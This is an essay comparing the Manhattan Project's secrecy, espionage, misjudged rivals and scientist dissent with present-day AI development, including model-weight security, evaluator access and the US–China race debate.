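The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle. He believed that the world could make progress only if science was completely open and stood above national disputes. He still went along with Szilard's plan in 1939, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

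Many scientists of the time had a more practical objection, that science corrects its errors through open criticism. The mistaken German measurement of graphite, for example, was in a secret report, so no foreign physicist could point out what was wrong with it. That secrecy helped the Americans, as did their own secrecy about the correct result. But secrecy also hurt Britain, an American ally, whose physicists had made the same mistake and went on believing it until the Americans told them.

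### Secrecy under Groves

When Leslie Groves took over in 1942, he made compartmentalisation the rule, so workers were told only what their own tasks required. Most of the 125,000 people employed at the project's peak did not know what they were helping to make. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer, its director, insisted that scientists could not design the bomb unless they could discuss all of it.

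Compartmentalisation could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described a trip to Oak Ridge, where workers were handling uranium solutions without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount is hazardous in solution. Once Feynman had explained the physics, the engineers could redesign the plant.

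The secrecy extended to Congress. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, quotes Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research, telling Roosevelt that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. Eventually they told a few politicians about the project, who were expected to approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet. The cost grew from Bush's original guess of $400 million to about $2 billion.

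The purpose of the bomb also changed, with very little discussion, from deterring a German bomb to a planned attack on Japan, which had no bomb. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb, so scientists who objected had almost nobody they could try to persuade. According to Wellerstein, the United States ended the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy and some badly mistaken beliefs, such as that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the American monopoly would last.

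This is strong evidence for a conclusion that Hatz reports from Zaidi and Dafoe, that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation. An open debate might have alerted Germany, or ended the project when the costs rose fivefold. A supporter of Groves could cite those risks to defend keeping the public out, but they are a weaker reason for letting so few people inside the government think about what the bomb was for.

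### The Soviet spies

Ord's account of Soviet espionage describes a large and systematic operation. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic programme, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet estimate puts the total at 10,000. Four of the most important sources were these:

| Spy | Position | Main information | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report | September 1941 |
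| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the implosion bomb; how to purify plutonium | October 1944 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Explosive lenses and the initiator, which starts the chain reaction | September 1945 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British programme, at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Very detailed design of the implosion bomb | October 1945 |

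Lyman Briggs had filed the British report away in Washington, so Cairncross's summary reached Moscow at about the same time as the British results reached American scientists, and possibly a little earlier.

Compartmentalisation limited some spies, but it did little about those whose work required broad knowledge. Greenglass could describe the parts that came through his workshop but not the theory behind them. Fuchs needed to understand the whole design to do his job, so he could give away more.

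Few of the spies wanted money, and some were offended when their handlers tried to pay them. Soviet recruiters found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it vast quantities of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. When Soviet officials asked for a kilogram of purified uranium, the Americans sent it but made sure that it was impure. Soviet agents shipped their stolen papers from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease goods and called them "Super Lend-Lease".

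In early 1945 a source, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium. Stalin had now learned from spies both that his allies were building the bomb and that they were trying to keep the ore from him. This fits another of Zaidi and Dafoe's arguments, that secrecy undermines the trust needed for cooperation. But Stalin was already distrustful, so it is hard to know how much difference the secrecy made.

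### How secrecy gave things away

Soviet physicists also noticed that the names of well-known nuclear physicists had vanished from American journals, which suggested that they were all working on something secret. Ord dates this discovery to 1940. The best-known case is from early 1942, when Georgy Flerov looked for foreign responses to his own work on fission, found none, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Moscow already had Cairncross's summary by then. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue. They might have kept printing harmless papers under the missing names, but that would have taken up the time of physicists they needed for the secret work.

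Groves knew that many of his scientists would go home after the war and talk, so he commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write a public account of the bomb project, known as the Smyth Report. Scientists could freely discuss what was in it, and anyone who revealed more risked prosecution. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered the separation of uranium, the building of reactors and the making of plutonium, but left out implosion.

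The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission build up in the fuel and absorb so many neutrons that the reactor shuts down. This had stopped the first large reactor at Hanford in 1944. The editors had meant to leave the sentence out, so they removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers later compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the deletion, and realised that the problem must be important.

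The rest of the Smyth Report probably helped other countries more than the Soviet Union, which used it mainly to check its spies' work. It also showed how much a capable outsider could work out. In early 1946 a group of physicists sent a publisher a book on the subject and argued that any physicist, American or Russian, could have learned its contents from the report and the recent literature.

### What the spying was worth

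By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the higher figure, which is based mainly on when Soviet scientists learned about plutonium. Spies told them about it in March 1943, and otherwise they would have had to wait for American publications in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so without the spies it would probably have done so in 1950 or 1951.

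| State | First fission bomb | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |

Britain built an atomic bomb later than the Soviet Union, even though British physicists had worked at Los Alamos. By 1945 the main obstacles to building a bomb were money, uranium and reactors. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, so it may have helped the Soviet program nearly as much as espionage did.

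### The secret that a bomb was possible

Weart lists nine discoveries that made the bomb possible. Physicists had published five of them by March 1939, and they made the other four over the following year but did not publish them. The knowledge that an atomic bomb would work at a price a state could afford was especially valuable to governments.

A bomb programme is worth paying for if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is its probability of success, *V* is the value of the weapon and *C* is the cost of the programme. In 1940 nobody knew *p* or *C* even roughly, so a cautious government had good reason to spend its money on tanks. After Hiroshima, any government could see that *p* was close to 1 for a state willing to spend what the Americans had spent. The Americans could not have used the weapon without revealing this. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that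 others were working on the bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima.

AI companies reveal the same kind of secret, that an approach works, whenever they release a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but kept its training method and raw reasoning secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Knowing that the approach worked must have made it easier for DeepSeek to commit people and chips to it, whatever else it knew.

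### How quickly AI secrets leak

Ord's main lesson for AI, drawn from Soviet espionage, is that researchers need to work on safety throughout development. Some people have suggested making AI more powerful first and sorting out safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord answers that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety work.

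The two-month figure fits the MAUD report, which British scientists finished in July 1941. Moscow had a summary of it by September. Some secrets lasted longer than the upper end of Ord's range. American physicists worked out the plutonium route to a bomb in May 1940, and the Soviets didn't hear of it for nearly three years. How long a secret lasted also depends on the date you count from. Szilard worked out the best layout for a reactor in July 1939, but nobody ran a reactor until December 1942. About three months later, Soviet scientists learned that such reactors could work.

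Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and had unusual advantages. It had invested heavily in spies, and many educated people in the West sympathised with communism. By one estimate, about 150 people at Cambridge University belonged to communist cells. Ord still guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers today.

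The weaker step in the argument is the inference that if ideas leak, rivals will be close behind. By October 1945 the Soviets had a detailed design for the implosion bomb, but they still needed almost four years to build one. If AI chips are as hard to obtain as uranium and reactors were, a developer might keep a useful lead even if all its ideas leaked. Ord's advice is still sound, because a developer that puts off safety work can't be sure of having that much time.

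The gap between American and Chinese models averages seven months in Epoch AI's data, which is within Ord's range. But the gap doesn't measure leaks, because Chinese companies have excellent researchers of their own and much of what they build on is in published papers. The gap also depends on how many chips they can get.

Some AI know-how has certainly been taken. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and computing systems while secretly involved with companies in China. The next month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can train its own model to imitate another model's answers,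 a technique called distillation.

A company that sells access to its model gives competitors a way to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, even if it guards its offices well.

### The case for stronger security

Security can be worthwhile even though it failed to stop Soviet spies. Germany and Japan learned very little about the American programme. Wellerstein puts this down largely to their feeble spying inside the United States, and notes that they missed several conspicuous leaks. But most people who might want to steal an AI model are also worse at spying than the Soviet Union was, and ordinary precautions may be enough to stop them.

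An AI model is also easier to steal than a bomb. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves and fit on a few disks. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Soviet spies got drawings, documents and small samples of uranium, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own version of the plutonium plant at Hanford. A company whose weights were stolen could lose its lead in a day, along with any time it had planned to spend on safety.

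This suggests protecting model weights much more strictly than general ideas, which tend to get out anyway. Strict protection would do little harm to public debate, because outsiders rarely need a copy of the weights to judge whether a company is taking unreasonable risks, though they do need evidence about what its models can do and how fast they are improving.

### Secret evidence about AI risk

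Companies don't always want to publish that evidence. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

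Fermi's graphite figure raised the same difficulty. It gave governments reason to worry, because it was evidence that a reactor was feasible, but it also showed how to build one. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research may likewise show competitors how to do it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how outsiders who see only the public version can miss a company's uncertainty. That version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that the catastrophic risk from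 the models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could veto or redact anything in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. To address this, the company gives evaluators deep access, similar to an employee's for one METR team, and lets them publish their conclusions.

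This arrangement is better than the one Congress had in 1944. The politicians whom Groves's colleagues let in on the secret had to approve the budget and keep quiet, whereas METR can disagree in public and disclose that Anthropic has removed something important. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence is missing.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies should keep as little of this evidence secret as possible. Cotra argues that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who gain less from speed, need the evidence to help set standards. Without it, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that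 trade secrets will keep some of the evidence private.

This is close to Bohr's view of science and has the same weakness, since competitors can use a public report to go faster as well as to improve safety. But a company could often publish the size of an effect, how it measured the effect and how uncertain the estimate is, without explaining how to reproduce the result. A competitor would have learned almost nothing about method from the difference between "less than two" and "about two" in Anthropic's August report.

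Giving outsiders more access creates more places to steal from. Cairncross was not a physicist, but he worked for a minister who received secret papers. Evaluators could become targets for the same reason. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would need protection at least as good as theirs.

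## The German bomb programme and the missile gap: two misjudged rivals

The Americans hid their bomb project from Germany fairly well but learned very little about Germany's. Until late 1944 they feared a close race with German physicists, although the German government had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. They expected the Soviet Union to deploy hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but it deployed only a handful.

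### Germany's early start and the decision of 1942

Germany had a military uranium project before the United States did. As Ord notes, a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 led directly to a project in the war office. In September the army recruited Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist. In December he reported that enriched uranium was the only way to make an explosive many times stronger than any yet known. By mid-1940 Germany also controlled the Norwegian heavy-water plant and a large stock of Belgian uranium.

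The German army lost interest in the bomb when the war stopped going to plan. In the winter of 1941–42, with German troops stuck outside Moscow, the army's weapons office reviewed research that might not produce results soon. The office's scientists estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive material, a range that includes the correct amount. They wanted to expand the work to an industrial scale, but their superiors handed most of it to a civilian research council.

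On 4 June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg and his colleagues what they could deliver. Speer recalled that they could promise nothing for three or four years, and that they asked for so little money that he urged them to take more. Speer mentioned the subject briefly to Hitler later that month. Nobody seems to have put a serious proposal to Hitler, although people sometimes write that he decided against the bomb.

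Research went on, mostly on a reactor, at a total cost of about 8 million marks (roughly $2 million), a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Rival groups competed for the same uranium and heavy water, which Allied sabotage in Norway had made scarcer. In the last experiment, in March 1945, Heisenberg's team lowered 664 cubes of uranium into heavy water in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. The pile multiplied the neutrons fed into it nearly sevenfold, which implies that each fission caused about 0.85 further fissions on average. The team needed about half as much material again to raise that number to 1, which Fermi had done in Chicago more than two years before.

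### Why Germany didn't build a bomb

Timing and the resources required mostly explain why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. As long as German leaders expected a short war, they saw no need for a weapon that would take years. Once they expected a long one, they needed the labour and steel for tanks and aircraft, and Allied bombers could have reached any uranium enrichment plant like the American one at Oak Ridge.

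Technical errors made the bomb look even further off. The wrong graphite measurement left the physicists dependent on heavy water. Ord cites evidence that they never considered a fast-neutron bomb, though this is hard to reconcile with the army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms. Historians still argue about who in Germany understood what. The regime had driven out many of the people who might have corrected such mistakes, and Nazi physicists had attacked Heisenberg for teaching Einstein's theories.

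The most disputed explanation is that the physicists didn't want Hitler to have a bomb. The journalist Robert Jungk popularised it in the 1950s. Heisenberg was more careful, writing that the physicists had understood how a bomb might work, kept control of the research, and been spared a moral decision because the task was too big for Germany in wartime. He also suggested that he had visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 partly to explore whether physicists on both sides might refrain from building bombs.

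### What Alsos and Farm Hall revealed

The Americans set up a mission called Alsos in late 1943 to follow the Allied armies and find out what German scientists had done. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit led its scientific work. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. After reading them for a few nights, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not have one soon. In April 1945 Alsos reached Haigerloch, took the reactor apart and dug up the uranium cubes, which the Germans had buried in a field.

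From July 1945 the British held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. When one of them wondered whether the house had microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, are therefore better evidence than anything the men later wrote for publication.

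On 6 August the group heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. That night he explained to Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, why he thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. His reasoning went like this:

- An explosion needs about 2⁸⁰ fissions, so the chain reaction must run for eighty generations.
- A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next, in a random direction each time.
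- After eighty random steps it will have strayed about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from where it began, so the lump must have that radius.

This is far too large. (A solid uranium ball of that size would weigh more than ten tons.) The lump only has to be big enough to keep *k* above 1, not to hold eighty generations of neutrons, and a bare sphere of about 50 kilograms is enough. Heisenberg worked out a much better theory within about a week and lectured on it to the others.

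Heisenberg's overestimate in 1945 of how much explosive material a bomb needed is evidence against the claim that he had quietly solved the problem and kept the answer from the Nazis. The evidence is not conclusive, because some witnesses remembered him telling Speer's meeting in 1942 that the explosive part of a bomb would be about the size of a pineapple. He may have known a smaller figure and forgotten where it came from. But a physicist who had seriously tried to design a bomb is unlikely to have made this mistake.

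The evidence also counts against the claim that the German physicists held back for moral reasons. Weizsäcker suggested that evening that they had failed because the physicists hadn't wanted to succeed, and Hahn replied that he didn't believe it. Max von Laue, another of the ten, later wrote that the group had worked out this version of events in conversation at Farm Hall, and that he had heard no ethical argument. In unsent letters to Heisenberg, published in 2002, Bohr described his firm impression in 1941 that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons.

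Heisenberg did say at Farm Hall that he was glad at heart to have worked on a reactor rather than a bomb, but no one there described a decision to refuse to build one. He also said that the physicists wouldn't have had the moral courage in spring 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. This fits his later account of the size of the task, and it is probably close to the truth. They weren't sure they could succeed, and promising Hitler's government a weapon and then failing would have been dangerous.

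### Why the Americans didn't know, and why they didn't stop

The refugee scientists judged Germany by its prewar physics, which was the best in the world. The little news that got out was alarming. In April 1941 a refugee physicist brought a message from Berlin that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work but couldn't hold out for long if the government pressed him. The Americans took this as a reason to hurry. The message is also some of the better evidence for Heisenberg's reluctance, although it came from a colleague.

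Secrecy made good intelligence harder to get. An agent who asked about uranium might reveal why the Allies were interested, and few intelligence officers knew enough about the project to recognise a useful answer. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no big programme. Leslie Groves wouldn't rely on that conclusion, and before the Normandy landings he sent radiation detectors to England in case the Germans had poisoned the beaches with reactor products. Silence from Germany could mean that nothing was happening or that the Germans were hiding their work well, as the Americans were.

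Goudsmit's findings showed that the original reason for the American project, fear of a German bomb, was mistaken. They changed very little, because that reason had already stopped mattering to nearly everyone involved. He recalled telling an officer that it was wonderful Germany had no bomb, since the Americans wouldn't have to use theirs. The officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. American planners had been discussing Japanese targets since 1943, the factories were nearly finished, and officials would have to justify $2 billion to Congress. One Los Alamos scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because the German danger had gone.

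### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American tests that year failed. In November a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower in the secret Gaither Report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground.

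| Date of official US estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

The early figures described what Soviet factories could produce in a crash programme, which the government had not ordered. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, expensive and slow to fuel, so the leader, Nikita Khrushchev, built very few and waited for a better design, while boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had found hardly any, but they covered only part of the country. From August 1960 satellites photographed much more of it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, recalled that the satellites had found four ICBMs, all at one site in northern Russia;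 the United States had about forty.

Several groups stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones that had less influence. Missile manufacturers stood to win orders. John Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, though it remains unclear whether he believed in it. Khrushchev also gained while his bluff lasted. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but couldn't publish his best evidence without revealing the spy flights.

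The Kennedy administration went ahead with a large build-up anyway. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted that year that the force was larger than it would have been with better information about Soviet plans. In October 1961 his deputy had publicly described how far ahead the Americans were. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers and passed the American total around 1970.

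### Belfield's warning

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on global catastrophic risks, used these two cases to warn people worried about AI. He argued that in both, able and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a dangerous dictatorship, pushed for a sprint, and mainly sped up the arrival of a dangerous technology. He thought the sprints might have brought the atomic bomb forward by as much as a decade and ICBMs by about five years. He advised people to make sure that a race exists before joining it, to be wary of secrecy, and to keep their influence as experts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws the same lesson for any government-run AGI programme, whose leaders might take reckless risks if they misjudged how close a rival was.

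The argument's weak point is that the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German physicists had discovered fission, and the army was paying for research into it. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew. Sprinting makes sense when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that a rival is racing, *L* is the expected loss that a sprint would prevent if the rival is racing, and *C* is the cost of the sprint. With Hitler as the rival, *L* was so large that even a small *p* would have justified a sprint.

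The Soviet Union did race later, first for the bomb and then for missiles. Belfield can reply that American sprints provoked it. That is plausible for the missiles of the 1960s, but Stalin had started a bomb programme before Hiroshima and would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. American officials have also underestimated a rival, expecting the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. So the cases don't show that a country should assume its rival is idle.

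The two cases do support rechecking *p* as evidence arrives and being willing to act on the result. Nobody could have known in 1941 that Germany would give up, but by December 1944 Goudsmit knew that it had, and the project still carried on. For AI, *C* may also include a greater chance of losing control of a hastily built system. That risk would remain even if the rival turned out not to be racing, and the sprint might persuade the rival to start.

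### What China's plans and spending show

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, is mainly about using AI across the economy. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, finds that the emphasis has moved from frontier research in the previous plan to productive deployment. The government's "AI Plus" policy is meant to bring AI into industry and public services. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises the policy as a goal of reaching 90% of the economy by 2030. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

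Progress towards such goals is hard to measure. *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives an official "penetration rate" of over 80% in key industries. Four days earlier, Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) reported that just over 30% of large industrial enterprises had adopted AI, so the two figures must measure different things.

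One phrase in the plan points the other way, committing China to exploring paths to AGI. According to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, this is the first major national policy document to mention the goal explicitly. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and in 2023 the party newspaper explained it in roughly that sense. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this reading no longer works, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to end China's dependence on foreign technology, including chips. China might want that independence in order to race for AGI, but it would want it anyway while Washington restricts its supplies.

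The spending looks even less like a sprint. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a believer in a Chinese race and a sceptic, collects the figures:

| Commitment | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China support, announced January 2025 | about $28 billion a year for five years | The whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials |
| Alibaba investment, announced in early 2025 | about $17.5 billion a year for three years | Cloud and AI hardware |
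| Industry ministry's AGI projects | Data centres of 1,024 chips each | General-purpose AI |
| Amazon investment in 2024, for comparison | $77.8 billion | All capital spending |

The believer answers that China would build bigger clusters if it could buy the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites, many of them underused. That is a good reply for early 2025, although the best chips matter more than the total number. ChinaTalk judges that the sceptic wins, mainly on government policy, but warns that the situation could change quickly.

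### What the laboratories want

Several Chinese companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the ultimate goal. Robin Li of the search company Baidu has argued that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it. These statements are weak evidence of intent, because chief executives in China, as in California, may talk about AGI to attract investors.

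Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Many Chinese researchers expect general intelligence to need a body that learns from the physical world, an approach that would suit a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. They also do work that an American laboratory would call a step towards AGI, but they don't use the term. MiniMax, known for its commercial products, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found over 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Anyone who relies on counting mentions of AGI in speeches and plans could therefore underestimate what Chinese laboratories are doing.

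### The critics of the race story and their opponents

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence in his 2025 paper *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target, and that the real race was between American companies, which used China to argue against regulation.

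Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes a case that recalls the missile gap. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But some companies gain from the opposite message. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has called export controls misguided. Having a stake in the answer is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is false.

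American officials have not accepted the criticism. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a discussion from June 2026, opens with recordings of two cabinet members, one of whom says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei give a more careful reply, that a democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. This argument requires only that Chinese companies are close behind and that their government could take over or direct their work, not that Beijing is already racing.

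The German comparison fails because Germany in 1944 was years from a bomb and had no factories that could make one, while Chinese companies already sell models only months behind the American ones. Those companies would be serious competitors even if their government wanted AI only for factories and hospitals. The missile comparison is also imperfect, because hardly anyone now claims that China is ahead. The disagreement is about what its government intends, and satellite photographs can't settle that.

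On the evidence up to late 2026, the Chinese state is mainly pursuing AI adoption and independence in chips, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI with much less money than their American rivals. Chinese laboratories still publish a great deal and give away many of their models, whereas American physicists began withholding their fission research in 1940. But governments can change course quickly. The Manhattan Project got top priority less than a year after the British report reached Roosevelt. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources together with a change in official tone. If a government began moving its scattered chips into a few large sites, it would struggle to hide this.

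## Dissent among the atomic scientists, 1944–1946

Fear of a German bomb had brought many physicists into the Manhattan Project, but only one of them left when that fear went away. Others stayed and objected from inside. Dissent here means an objection to a programme's aims, use or secrecy by people who work on it or advise it. During 1944 and 1945, scientists unsuccessfully asked American leaders to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb, to demonstrate it before using it, and to offer Japan terms first. After the war, some of them helped to end the army's control of atomic energy.

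American scientists had been under orders since 1941 to keep out of policy. When Vannevar Bush took the British MAUD report to Roosevelt, he mentioned that British scientists also advised their government on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt reserved such questions for a small committee of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists. The government could have asked for their written advice and still been free to ignore it.

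### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He soon decided that the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union would not last after the war and that an arms race would follow. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes the memoranda he wrote for Roosevelt. He argued that bombs would become easier to make, so any American lead would be temporary, and that the danger would remain unless an agreement opened every country's laboratories and factories to inspection. He thought no government would accept that much openness if it distrusted the country proposing it, so the Americans needed to consult the Soviets as allies before they had a bomb, because a later offer would look like coercion.

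Robert Oppenheimer described what happened next in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and Roosevelt, told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent back an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London. When Bohr met Churchill that spring, Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr hardly managed to speak. In late August Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt and left with high hopes.

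About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's family home in Hyde Park and turned Bohr down. Their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he was leaking nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer pointed out that Bohr had never suggested telling the world. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to speak privately to Stalin.

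Bohr may have come under suspicion partly because a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Kapitza, had written inviting him to Russia, and partly because he had suggested to Roosevelt that scientists who trusted one another could help prepare for talks. But the people guarding the secret were less worried than the politicians. Bush (1944), in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, reported that he and Leslie Groves saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project. Bohr kept his liberty and his place in the project, but he lost his access to the President and never got the meeting he wanted with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War.

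Bush's memorandum also records that in September 1944, more than ten months before Hiroshima, Roosevelt asked him whether to use the bomb on Japan or only test it in the United States and threaten Japan with it. Bush replied that the question deserved careful discussion but could wait, and Roosevelt agreed.

Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. Roosevelt didn't know that, so the point supports the plan more than it counts against him. Because of the spies, telling Stalin privately about the bomb in 1944 would have shown some candour while revealing almost nothing new. It is much more doubtful that this would have prevented the arms race, since Bohr himself recognised that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government.

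### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked the head of the British team, James Chadwick, for permission to go home.

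Chadwick told Rotblat that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file on him, with allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken one security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but the file also contained dated conversations that he could easily show were invented. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

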